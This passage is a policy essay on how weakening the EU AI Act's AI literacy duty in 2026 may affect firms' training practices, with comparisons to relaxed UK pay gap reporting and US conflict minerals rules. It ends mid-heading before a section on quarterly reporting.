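# Does turning binding AI safety duties into encouraged practices change what firms do?

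## How a legal duty or an encouragement can change what a firm does

Governments influence firms through both binding duties and encouragement. A binding duty is a rule that a named party must follow and that an authority or court can enforce. An encouraged practice is one that public bodies recommend or support but the law leaves optional for firms. Lawmakers downgrade a duty when they repeal it, lower its standard, move it to someone else or suspend its enforcement.

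The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliged firms to train the staff who work with AI in AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU law, suggested replacing that duty with one on governments to encourage training. The law adopted in July 2026 went less far. It kept a duty on firms but weakened it. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that firms once had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy and must now "support the development" of it.

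It is hard to predict from the legal text what firms will do when a duty becomes an encouragement. Suppose the law stops requiring firms to train staff. A hospital that trains staff because untrained people make expensive mistakes will continue. A warehouse that trains staff because an inspector might visit will probably stop. A shop that no inspector ever visited may never have trained its staff at all. Training could therefore collapse or not change at all, depending on how many firms of each kind there are.

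### The parts of a duty

Political scientists have a method for breaking rules into components. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) proposed a syntax that sorts statements about conduct into rules, norms and shared strategies, and Frantz and Siddiki's *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) refined it. The components include the actor, the action, the circumstances, a word for how strongly the statement compels the actor, and an "or else", the consequence of a violation. For duties on firms, it helps to split the "or else" further, because the inspector, the fine and the lawsuit can come from different places. The table does this for an invented duty on firms that screen job applicants with AI.

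| Part | The duty at full strength | A downgrade of that part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Every firm that screens applicants with AI | The labour ministry |
| Verb | "shall ensure" that reviewers are competent | "shall support" or "shall encourage" their competence |
| Standard | Each reviewer passes a practical test every year | Each reviewer has "suitable" knowledge |
| Supervisor | An inspectorate visits firms and reads their records | The inspectorate keeps its powers and loses its staff |
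| Sanction | A fine of up to 50,000 euros | A two-year pause in fines |
| Civil liability | Rejected applicants can claim damages if nobody trained the reviewer | Applicants lose that claim |

The verb in a legal duty affects what counts as compliance. A firm that must ensure its reviewers are competent has failed to meet its duty if they remain incompetent. A firm that must only support their competence can cite a course it offered as evidence of compliance, and a ministry that must encourage competence can cite a leaflet it published.

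In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) analyzed the Act's wording to prepare it for automated reasoning. They found that "shall" mainly marks obligations and "may" permissions, that some duties bind only a particular kind of actor, and that many phrases, such as "strictly necessary", describe matters of degree. A regulator could soften a duty that relies on such a phrase by publishing a more lenient interpretation, without an amendment to the Act.

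They also describe duties that arise only when somebody has broken another duty. The organisations that assess AI systems under the Act must meet certain requirements, and if one stops meeting them, the national authority "shall" restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The consequence of the assessor's breach is therefore a duty on the authority. If lawmakers changed that "shall" to "may", the assessor's own duty would be weaker even though its wording stayed the same.

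A legal duty can also have a supervisor but carry no fine of its own and be hard to enforce through civil claims. When the Act's training duty first applied, in February 2025, Cabral (2025) observed that the Act attached no fine to it, although supervisory authorities had non-financial powers and member states could add their own penalties. Cabral thought civil claims were possible but hard to win, since a claimant would struggle to link a specific harm to missing training. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission thought authorities would probably take missing training into account when a firm had breached some other obligation. A firm that neglected training could therefore face a larger penalty for the other breach.

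*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) argues that outside routine behaviour there is nearly always some "or else", meaning a consequence for not complying. It therefore disputes what it reports as the main distinction in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, that rules have an "or else" and norms do not. For example, a firm that ignores a recommendation may lose a customer. The size of the consequence is probably a better predictor of what a firm does than its legal label.

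### A model of adoption

A firm adopts a practice if

b + m + pF + l ≥ c

where b is the practice's benefit to the firm itself, m is pressure from customers, insurers and peers, p is the chance of a penalty and F its size, l is the expected legal liability that the practice would avert, and c is the practice's cost. Every term except p is in euros. The product pF is the expected penalty.

Suppose a training programme would cost each of 100 firms 20,000 euros, and l is zero. An untrained firm has a 10% chance of a 50,000-euro penalty, so pF is 5,000 euros. Suppose also that b + m is above 20,000 euros for forty firms, between 15,000 and 20,000 for fifteen, and below 15,000 for the other forty-five. With the duty in force, fifty-five firms train their staff. Forty of them would do so anyway, and fifteen do so only because of the expected penalty. The remaining forty-five break the law, because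 b + m plus the expected penalty is still less than the cost of training. If the duty is repealed, the fifteen stop training and the other firms act as before.

If the chance of a penalty is cut to 1%, the expected penalty falls to 500 euros, and the duty changes what a firm does only if its b + m is at least 19,500. If the fifteen firms in the middle are spread evenly over their range, one or two of them meet that condition. Repeal then changes almost nothing, because nearly sixty firms were already ignoring the duty. The duty still has value, because raising the chance of a penalty to 10% would bring in thirteen or fourteen more firms without changing the text, and repeal gives up that option.

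A firm can still face liability after a duty is repealed. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. If the firms in the 10% example still faced an expected liability of 2,000 euros after repeal, six of the fifteen firms in the middle would keep up their training.

Much encouragement takes the form of soft law, meaning official recommendations, guidelines, targets and codes that have no binding legal force. One example is the Bundesnetzagentur's list of suggested course content, which it calls "neither binding nor exhaustive". The same page points firms to free courses and instructors. This help lowers c, and it may raise m by giving customers something definite to ask about. If free material cut the cost of training from 20,000 to 17,000 euros, nine of the fifteen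 firms would continue after repeal. Keeping all fifteen would take a saving of 5,000 euros per firm, equal to the expected penalty that repeal removed. Encouragement can therefore replace a weakly enforced duty at little cost, but the cost rises with the expected penalty.

### What the model leaves out

Some managers obey a rule because it is the law, however unlikely a fine is. Economists have looked for this effect in laboratory experiments on obligations. Where the effect is strong, repealing even an unenforced duty removes a reason to do what it required, so the 1% example understates the change.

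Habit and past spending make firms more likely to keep a practice after the duty is repealed. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 euros went on writing the course and hiring someone to teach it, and keeping it going costs 8,000. All fifteen firms in the middle would then continue after repeal, at least until the trainer leaves. A new firm would face the full 20,000 and might never start the course. The damage from repeal would therefore appear slowly, mostly in firms that were never under the duty.

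The expected penalty is also too simple a measure of enforcement. Firms often comply with environmental rules even though fines are low and rare. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Harrington's 1988 explanation that regulators target "bad" firms, and "good" firms behave well even though the penalties they face are small. On that account, firms comply to protect their standing with the regulator, which may be worth far more than one year's expected penalty.

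The law also affects m. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist Lauren Edelman followed personnel practices in 52 American organisations. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had changed norms so that arbitrary treatment of employees no longer looked legitimate, and that formal protections for employees spread as a result. If a duty helped create the peer pressure that now sustains a practice, we cannot tell from the model whether that pressure would last for years after repeal or fade without the law's support.

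Firms can comply symbolically by adopting the visible form of a practice, such as a policy or certificate, without changing the work itself. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that American anti-discrimination law is so broad and ambiguous that managers largely decide what it means day to day, and that the policies they produce are often symbolic. Courts then treat the existence of a policy or training programme as a sign of fair practice without asking whether it works. *Organizations and Law* (Talking About Organizations, 2024), a podcast episode on Edelman's earlier articles, says that organisations are left to work out compliance for themselves when a law has ambiguous terms, focuses on procedures and is weakly enforced. A duty to take unspecified steps towards AI literacy, with no fine of its own in the Act, fits that description fairly well.

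The law can even reward symbolic compliance. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* pointed out that several branches of American law reduce or remove an organisation's liability if it can show that it has "effective" internal compliance structures, although there is little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct.

The model can be extended to include a token version of the training that costs 2,000 euros, brings the firm no benefit of its own, and looks the same as the real training to customers, inspectors and courts. The firm then gets m, pF and l in full from either version, so those terms cancel when it compares the two. It prefers real training only if b is at least 18,000 euros, the difference in cost. Raising the fine would therefore increase the number of certificates without increasing competence, and repealing the duty might greatly reduce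 the number of certificates with hardly any loss of competence.

Real cases are less stark because inspectors can often tell a video from a course. Hawn and Ioannou write that organisations can respond to outside pressure symbolically, substantively or not at all. They trace the choice to how salient the issue is to managers and what managers expect to lose and gain by acting.

### The threat of a future law

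A voluntary code is a set of commitments that firms sign without being legally required to. They may still sign under a legislative threat, a credible prospect that binding law will follow if voluntary action falls short. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which this threat leads the polluters to negotiate.

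The threat of a new law resembles an expected penalty, pF, where p is the chance of the law and F is the extra cost it would impose. But a new law applies to the whole industry, including firms that had already adopted the encouraged practices, so each firm would prefer that the others make the effort to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied this problem under the threat of an emissions tax and found that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part.

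A stronger threat of regulation does not always lead firms to do more. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) found that greater uncertainty about whether a bill will appear or pass can raise or lower what firms do voluntarily.

Firms can also reduce the threat of regulation by regulating themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) described simulations based on people's stated support for stricter regulation. The pro-regulation side won in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% when many companies adopted shallow measures, and 4% when many adopted deep ones. Most of the political protection came from the number of companies taking part, which gives an industry good reason to write a code that every company can sign.

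In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to honour a commitment to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A simple deterrence model predicts the effect of surveillance but not the effect of the threat. The threat was of sanctions on facilities, not of a future statute, so the finding applies only loosely to AI safety duties. Still, it suggests that firms may not carry out commitments they make under pressure.

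### What good evidence looks like

The most direct measure of a downgrade's effect is the retention rate, the share of complying firms that keep up a practice after the duty ends. In the example with a 10% chance of a penalty, forty of fifty-five firms continue, a retention rate of 73%. With a 1% chance, the rate is about 96%. It is higher under the weakly enforced duty because nearly all the firms that complied wanted the practice anyway. A retention rate therefore means little without the number of firms that complied beforehand. It also leaves out firms founded after the repeal.

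A study also needs a comparison group. If the number of firms that train staff falls from 55 to 45 after repeal, a recession may have caused some of the fall. If the number also falls from 55 to 50 among similar firms still under the duty, the best estimate of the repeal's effect is five firms, not ten. Researchers need to measure the quality of training as well as whether firms provide it. Testing whether staff can spot a faulty AI output might reveal symbolic compliance, which counting firms with a training policy will not.

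Studies of voluntary codes also suffer from self-selection, because the firms that volunteer differ from those that don't. If the 100 firms are offered a training code after repeal, the forty that already train will sign first, because they don't have to change anything. A researcher who compares signatories with the rest will find that all the signatories train and none of the others do, and may credit the code with the whole difference even though it had no effect.

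Past conduct is one such difference. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, but they found evidence of this only among facilities with clean compliance records. Regulators also scrutinized self-policing facilities less, which gives a firm with something to hide a reason to volunteer. A voluntary code can therefore look more or less effective than it is, depending on which firms join.

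Repeals are somewhat better for research, because a firm does not usually choose whether a repeal applies to it. But lawmakers choose which duties to repeal, and they may pick ones that firms already ignore. A small effect from repealing an ignored duty would be weak evidence of what happens when lawmakers repeal a duty that firms had taken seriously.

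## The AI training duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act reaches almost every organisation in the EU that uses AI at work. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and market them or put them into service under their own name, such as a software house that sells a chatbot. It also applies to deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, such as a bakery that answers customers' emails with the chatbot. Personal non-professional use is exempt. Most of the Act's duties depend on how risky a system is, but this one applies regardless of risk.

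Nobody estimated beforehand what the duty would cost. It was not in the Commission's original proposal for the Act. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, added it during negotiations, after the Commission had written its impact assessment. The duty took effect on 2 February 2025, eighteen months before most of the Act was due to apply.

### What the 2024 text required

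Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new versions of Article 4 together. The old version required firms to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI ..." among staff and anyone else who operated AI systems on the firm's behalf, such as contractors. When choosing these measures, firms had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the systems, and on whom.

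The words "to their best extent" made the old Article 4 mostly what lawyers call a duty of means, which is a duty to take suitable steps rather than to reach a stated result. A firm that had done its best complied even if one of its employees learned nothing. But the steps had to aim at a sufficient level of AI literacy, so an inspector could ask how the firm had decided what its staff needed to know and how close they were to knowing it.

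The Act never specified what level of AI literacy was sufficient. Its definition of the term does not mention training hours, a syllabus or a test. The 2026 amendments kept this definition and changed only what firms must do about AI literacy.

### How the wording changed between November 2025 and July 2026

The Commission's plan to convert the duty fully into an encouragement did not become law.

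Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, the Commission and member states "shall encourage" firms to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The only binding duty left in Article 4 would have fallen on public bodies. The Irish law firm William Fry compared the texts for its clients in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) and concluded that AI literacy "would no longer be a legal obligation".

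The proposal also dropped the phrase "to their best extent", so governments were to encourage firms to meet a standard that was, on paper, slightly stricter than the one firms had been obliged to meet. Probably nobody intended this, and it would hardly have mattered, because firms would no longer have been legally required to meet the standard.

Not all governments wanted to take over the duty. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments that 21 member states sent in February 2026 on a draft of the Council's position. Estonia objected to moving the duty to member states and the Commission. It suggested that they support firms instead, especially small ones, and added that "the solution does not have to be one-size-fits-all". Ireland asked for guidance on what the change would mean for governments and for the authorities that supervise AI products.

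The Council nevertheless kept the Commission's approach when it settled its negotiating position on 13 March. Its main additions were that governments should take account of existing European digital skills frameworks when encouraging training, and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, should recommend common objectives. The Council also stated that encouragement would complement the Act's other training duties, such as the one for people who oversee high-risk systems.

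On 18 March, Parliament's two lead committees adopted a joint position that opposed the Commission and kept the obligation on providers and deployers, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act and the 2026 Compliance Date* (2026). The full Parliament followed on 26 March. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 569 votes for the amendments, 45 against and 23 abstentions. That vote covered the whole package, including a ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures, so it doesn't measure support for the training duty alone.

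The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarises Parliament's position as follows: firms would support the improvement of their staff's AI literacy, while the Commission and member states would encourage and support AI literacy in society. By late March, none of the three institutions (Parliament, the Council and the Commission) was proposing to keep firms' duty to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy.

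| Version | Who must act on staff literacy | What they must do | Level of literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures "to ensure" it | "A sufficient level", to the firm's "best extent" |
| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and member states | "Encourage" firms to take measures | "A sufficient level", as a recommendation |
| Council, 13 March 2026 | Commission and member states, with the AI Board's help | "Encourage" firms, using European skills frameworks | "A sufficient level", as a recommendation |
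| Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Support its improvement | Improvement, with no sufficient level to reach |
| Adopted text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take measures "to support the development" of it | No specific level for any individual |

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a four-column negotiating table dated 8 May 2026, sets the three positions beside a draft agreement. The draft followed Parliament on the central question of who carries the duty. The skills frameworks and the Board's recommendations came from the Council. Estonia got more or less what it had asked for in February.

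Parliament approved the result on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, only three days after publication, because legislators wanted it in place before most of the AI Act began to apply in August.

### What the adopted text asks of a firm

Under the new Article 4, in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), firms "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before. They must still consider those people's knowledge, the context of use and the people affected. Under a new sentence, firms need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

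The new sentence weakens the duty less than it seems to, because the old text did not require a guarantee either. The change from "ensure" to "support the development" matters more. For example, an estate agency whose thirty employees write property listings with a chatbot might send everyone a one-hour video and record who watched it. An inspector might then find that half the staff don't know that a chatbot can make up details about a property.

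Under the 2024 text, that finding would have counted against the agency. Its staff's literacy was below any sensible "sufficient level", and it would have had to argue that one video was the best it could do. The agency seems to have a fairly strong answer under the adopted text, because it can say that the video supported the development of literacy and that the law does not require it to guarantee what any employee knows.

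A firm must still fit its measures to its staff and to how they use AI, which is now probably the most demanding part of the article. Its claim to have complied would be weaker if, for example, it showed a video about self-driving cars to staff who use AI for other work. An authority challenging token training would do better to ask whether the training suited the work than whether the staff had learned enough. A firm that does nothing breaches Article 4 under the adopted text, as it did under the old one, but would not have done so under the Commission's proposal.

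The second and third paragraphs require the Commission and member states to support firms' efforts, especially those of small firms. They also require the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Board to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Article 4 sets no deadline for the examples or the recommendations, but the same law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale.

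The Commission's examples could matter more than the article's wording. A manager who reads "support the development of AI literacy" learns very little about what to do, and will look for an example from a firm of similar size to copy. The lower legal standard may do little harm if the examples show staff practising on the tools they use, but if they show a short generic course, that course is likely to become the norm. The Commission can start from the repository of AI literacy practices it already runs, which, according to data.europa.eu, it filled through two surveys.

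### The case for lowering the standard

Recital 8 of the adopted law explains the change on the grounds that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy do not suit all types of firms and create an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones. It also says that AI literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

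The Commission's version of the recital had gone further and called the duty "ineffective in achieving the objective". The legislators left that claim out, with good reason. When the Commission made it, the duty had applied for nine and a half months and public supervision had not begun. The Commission also acknowledged that it had no reliable calculations of the Act's cost to businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

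It had also described the duty as a one-size-fits-all solution, which is odd, because the article required firms to adapt their measures to their staff and circumstances. Firms had made nearly the opposite complaint. At a meeting with the Commission in September 2025, they said that nobody knew what compliance required and that supervisory authorities had wide discretion to decide what was sufficient. That uncertainty is a burden, especially for a small firm without a lawyer, but clear guidance might have removed much of it without changing the law.

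Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that small and medium-sized firms had asked for more support tools, guidance and simplified compliance rather than legal changes. Larger business groups were mostly worried about other parts of the Act, though Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, supported the change to the AI literacy duty. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE concentrated on the timetable, asking legislators to deal with the deadlines first and then "properly assess whether the AI Act works in practice".

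The evidence on cost comes largely from a survey that the Commission ran in the second half of September 2025 among signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses. Of the 37 firms that answered the question on Article 4, 20 (54%) said they had incurred additional costs because it was unclear what the article required, although they were already taking steps to improve their staff's AI literacy. About 36% put the extra cost at up to 10,000 euros a year and about 17% at between 10,000 and 50,000 euros.

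These firms don't represent the wider economy well, because they had volunteered to comply early and nearly half had more than 750 employees. The Commission recognised that large firms were overrepresented and that training costs them more in total, so it assumed a much lower average of up to 1,000 euros per firm per year, on top of what firms would spend on AI literacy anyway. It multiplied this by its estimate of 222,750 EU firms that use AI and have at least ten employees, which gave an estimated saving of up to 222.75 million euros a year.

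As Niestadt notes, this was the largest single saving in the proposed changes to the AI Act, about half of the total. It depends almost entirely on the 1,000-euro assumption. If the true average were 300 euros, the saving would fall to about 67 million euros. The calculation also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, although the duty applied to them too and the argument for change rested on the burden for smaller firms. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided", which seems a fair description of this estimate.

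The estimate implies a forecast of what firms would do, because a firm saves money when a duty ends only if it stops doing something. For another part of the same package, the Commission valued an hour of staff time at 40 euros. At that rate, 1,000 euros buys 25 hours a year, or half an hour per person in a firm of fifty. Some of the 1,000 euros would also have gone on legal advice and record-keeping, leaving even less for training. So the Commission was assuming that the legal duty added very little to what firms did voluntarily.

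If that assumption is right, repeal would have done little harm to training but also brought businesses little relief. The Commission cannot easily claim both a large burden and a small loss of training unless most of the money was going on paperwork. That is possible, and the survey answers about uncertainty suggest it, but nobody has published a breakdown of the spending that would settle the question.

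The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It described its amendments as technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But for Article 4, it could have compared options such as keeping the duty and publishing guidance, exempting the smallest firms, limiting the duty to riskier systems, or lowering the standard, which the legislators eventually did.

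### The case for keeping the duty on firms

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's plan in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies argued that public support for AI literacy should complement firms' duty, not replace it.

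A practical argument for that view is that only the employer knows which AI systems a firm uses, who uses them and what goes wrong. A government can pay for a good online course, but only the employer can give a nurse or a clerk two hours away from normal work to take it. Public support makes training cheaper for firms that want to train, but does much less to get uninterested firms to do it.

Niestadt reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was also concerned about the reversal of the duty, and that the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The doctors' position carries some weight because doctors are among the people employers would have to train.

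Recital 8's remark about strategic priorities does not answer this objection. If all firms treated AI literacy as a priority, the duty would add no burden and nobody would need to relax it. The duty matters for firms that do not treat it as a priority. A better reply would be that a vague duty with no fine would not have changed those firms' behaviour anyway, and the Act's rules on penalties partly support that reply.

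### Penalties and supervision

Article 99 of the AI Act lists maximum fines, but none for Article 4, in either its old or its new form. By comparison, a firm that engages in a prohibited AI practice risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and a deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems risks up to 15 million euros or 3%.

That leaves any fine to the member states, which had to notify the Commission of their penalty rules and supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Many missed the deadline. A company that ignores Article 4 might therefore be fined in one country, formally warned in another and face no consequence in a third.

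A modest national fine would do little by itself to make firms train their staff. Suppose a country sets the fine at 10,000 euros and its authority checks one firm in a hundred each year. The expected penalty for an untrained firm is then 100 euros a year, a tenth of the extra cost that the Commission assumed for compliance, so a firm that trains its staff has some other reason for doing so. To make the expected penalty match that cost, the authority would have to check one firm in ten each year or the country would have to raise the fine to 100,000 euros.

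Public supervision of Article 4 began in August 2026, days after the new wording took effect. The original standard had been law for almost eighteen months, and no public authority had enforced it.

This makes the old duty a poor test of what binding law can do. While it was binding, firms faced only the prospect of later supervision, and after November 2025 they also knew that the Commission wanted to abolish it. A manager deciding on a training budget in December 2025 had good reason to wait, so some firms may have reacted to the downgrade months before it happened.

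The effects of the summer 2026 changes are just as hard to interpret. The standard was lowered on 27 July, which should reduce the pressure on firms, but supervision started within days, which should increase it. A firm quite possibly faced more legal pressure to train its staff in September 2026, under the weaker text, than in September 2025, under the stronger one.

### What firms did

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, found that 48% of German firms offered no AI training in mid-2024, before the duty applied. A later survey put the figure at 43%. It is not safe to conclude from the five-point drop that the duty worked, or from the large share of firms still offering no training that it failed.

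AI use among German firms nearly doubled over the same period, and firms that use AI have more reason to train people in it. A made-up example shows that this growth could produce Bitkom's two figures without any effect from the law. Suppose 80% of firms that use AI offer training, and 45% of firms that don't yet use it offer training in preparation. If 20 firms in 100 use AI, 52 offer training and 48 do not. If 35 use AI and both training rates stay the same, about 57 offer training and 43 do not.

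The duty could also have prevented a fall in the training rate among AI users, an effect that comparing the two percentages would not show. Firms that adopted AI early were probably keener on it, and on training, than firms that adopted it a year later, so without the duty the rate might have fallen as the later firms started using AI.

Chance could also explain the difference. If each survey had covered 600 randomly chosen firms, the margin of error on the change would be about 5.6 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than the change itself. The samples also differed, and a few more large firms in the second one would raise the training figure, because large firms use AI more. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5% of all EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with 41% of large ones.

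An offer of training also doesn't show how many people take it up. Suppose a manufacturer with 1,000 employees sends twenty programmers on an AI course, while everyone at a ten-person design studio spends a day learning to check the output of an image generator. A survey of firms would count the two the same, but a survey of employees would give very different results for them. Article 4 covers everyone who operates AI systems on a firm's behalf, so the share of those people who receive training is closer to what the law is about than the share of firms that offer any.

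In the AI Pact survey, the firms that reported extra costs had started on AI literacy before the law required it, so the duty cannot explain why they began. It did lead them to spend more. The survey does not show whether they spent the money on better training or on better records of the training they already had. If they spent it mostly on records, the duty was producing symbolic compliance even among firms that had volunteered to follow the Act early.

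A better study would follow the same firms over several years, including only those that already used AI at the start. It would record how many of the people who work with AI had received training, and what they had practised. It would also need a comparison group of firms not subject to the duty, which could not come from any member state because the duty applies across the whole EU. Researchers could use firms in Britain or Switzerland, but they would have to exclude those whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, because the Act covers them too. The remaining firms would be smaller and more local than the EU firms they were meant to match.

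## Reporting and audit duties that were made optional or left unenforced

The effects of relaxing a duty are easiest to measure when the practice leaves a public record. Governments have removed or stopped enforcing duties to publish pay gaps, trace minerals from a war zone, report to investors every quarter and have accounts audited, and officials or academics then counted the firms that continued. Firms' responses varied widely. About nine in ten kept up the quarterly reports, but fewer than half of small Swedish companies kept their auditor.

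### British pay gap reports during the pandemic

Every year, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff must publish the difference between men's and women's pay. They take the figures on a fixed date in spring and have about a year to publish them. According to Rightsnet (2020), the regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, can normally investigate employers that don't report, and a court could then impose an unlimited fine.

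On 24 March 2020, the day after the government announced the first Covid-19 lockdown, the regulator and the Government Equalities Office suspended enforcement for that year's gender pay gap reports. Private employers had eleven days left before their deadline. Parliament had not changed the law, but besides pausing fines, the announcement meant there would be "no expectation on employers" to report, according to the law firm DWF's *Gender pay gap* (2020). Mayer Brown, another law firm, told clients in *Gender Pay Gap Reporting to be Voluntary in 2020* (2020) that companies no longer had to publish their figures, although officials encouraged any that wished to do so.

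About 6,000 employers reported their gender pay gaps despite the suspension of enforcement, compared with around 11,800 the year before, according to CMS's *Six month suspension to the enforcement of gender pay gap reporting*. That is about 51%, but it probably overstates how many employers report when they have a choice, because just over 3,000 had already reported when the suspension was announced. Law360's *UK Gov't Suspends Gender Pay-Gap Rules Amid Pandemic* (2020) puts these early reporters at 26% of the employers expected to report, which implies a total of about 11,500. About 3,000 of the remaining 8,500 or so reported after the announcement, or 35%. The early reporters were probably keener than the rest, and many would have published without a duty, so the true rate for all employers is likely to be between 35% and 51%.

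The pandemic makes even this range hard to interpret. Brightmine's *Gender pay gap reporting and the impact of coronavirus (COVID-19)* puts the share of employers that had reported by 5 April at 33% in hotels, catering and leisure, 36% in retail and 38% in construction, but 71% in local government and 83% among central government departments. Hotels had just closed, and their payroll staff had more urgent work. Some hotels would have missed the deadline even under threat of a fine.

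The missing reports also made the remaining ones less useful. An average calculated from the 2020 reports would give too much weight to civil servants and too little to shop workers, and it could differ from the previous year's average even if no employer had changed what it paid. Readers could still look up a single employer, but they could no longer compare a hotel company with most of its competitors.

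Enforcement resumed the following year, but the regulator gave employers until 5 October 2021, six months after the usual deadline, before it would act. It encouraged those that could report on time to do so, according to the UK government's *Gender pay gap reporting*. The 2020 figures therefore show how many employers skipped a report when officials excused them for one year. They are weak evidence of how many would have stopped reporting for good, because an employer might skip one report and still keep the payroll system and staff that produce it.

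### Tracing conflict minerals in the United States

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to make companies disclose whether they use such minerals from the region. Under the SEC's rule, a company whose products need these metals must first make a reasonable inquiry into their country of origin. If the inquiry points to the DRC or a neighbouring country, the company must carry out due diligence by tracing the minerals back through its suppliers. The rule allows a company to buy minerals that fund a militia and, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, only requires it to report doing so.

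In April 2017, after a court struck down part of the conflict minerals rule, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that reported their first inquiry but skipped the due diligence the rule still required. The relief was meant to be provisional, but Skadden's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026* advises companies that it remains in effect for some of the due diligence provisions.

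The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the filings every year. Companies made 1,321 filings in 2014, the first year, and 1,005 in 2022, according to Mondaq's *GAO reports on conflict minerals compliance in 2022*. The decline began before the 2017 announcement. Companies made 1,230 filings in 2016, as Lumb (2017) reports, and 1,117 in 2018. The number fell by about 45 a year from 2014 to 2016, 57 a year from 2016 to 2018, and 28 a year from 2018 to 2022. Companies also stop filing when they merge or leave the stock market, so the difference of about a dozen filings a year between the first two periods is too small to attribute to the SEC.

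The SEC still required companies to file, so these counts mostly show whether companies treated the relief on due diligence as permission to ignore the whole rule. Few seem to have done so. Filings rose in 2023 for the first time since 2014, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

The best figure on due diligence, which nobody was enforcing, comes from the 2018 filings. *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance* states that 94% of the companies required to do due diligence reported doing it. The figure has two weaknesses as a measure of how many companies kept up the practice. First, GAO estimated it from a sample of 100 filings, and its estimates from a sample of that size in 2016 had a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Second, a company's own initial inquiry determines whether it has to do due diligence. A company that wanted to save money could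 inquire less thoroughly, conclude that its minerals came from elsewhere, and so be excluded from the 94% calculation.

Earlier figures don't show whether this happened. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) estimated that 79% of filers did due diligence in 2015, but that is a share of all filers, including those with no duty to do it. It therefore can't be compared with the 94% to conclude that due diligence became more common once enforcement stopped.

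Most companies probably carried on because stopping would have saved little and looked bad. By 2017 they had spent three years building questionnaires for their suppliers, and many received similar ones from their own customers. A company that described its due diligence one year and omitted it the next would have had to explain the gap to campaigners and investors. SEC staff could withdraw their announcement at any time, so a company that dismantled its system might soon have had to rebuild it.

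Companies mostly kept up the procedure, but it often didn't tell them where their minerals came from. In 2022, 53% of the companies that investigated further could not determine the origin, according to Kavanagh. The experts and industry representatives GAO consulted for its 2024 report thought the rule had encouraged companies to track minerals better, though many attempts still fail because of smuggling, especially of gold. Mining Weekly's *Some US companies still failing to meet conflict minerals rules, GAO says* reports that GAO also found some companies did not meet the disclosure requirements at all. Tracing minerals was already a problem while the SEC was enforcing the duty, so the relief cannot be the main cause.

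### Quarterly reports to investors in Britain and Singapore

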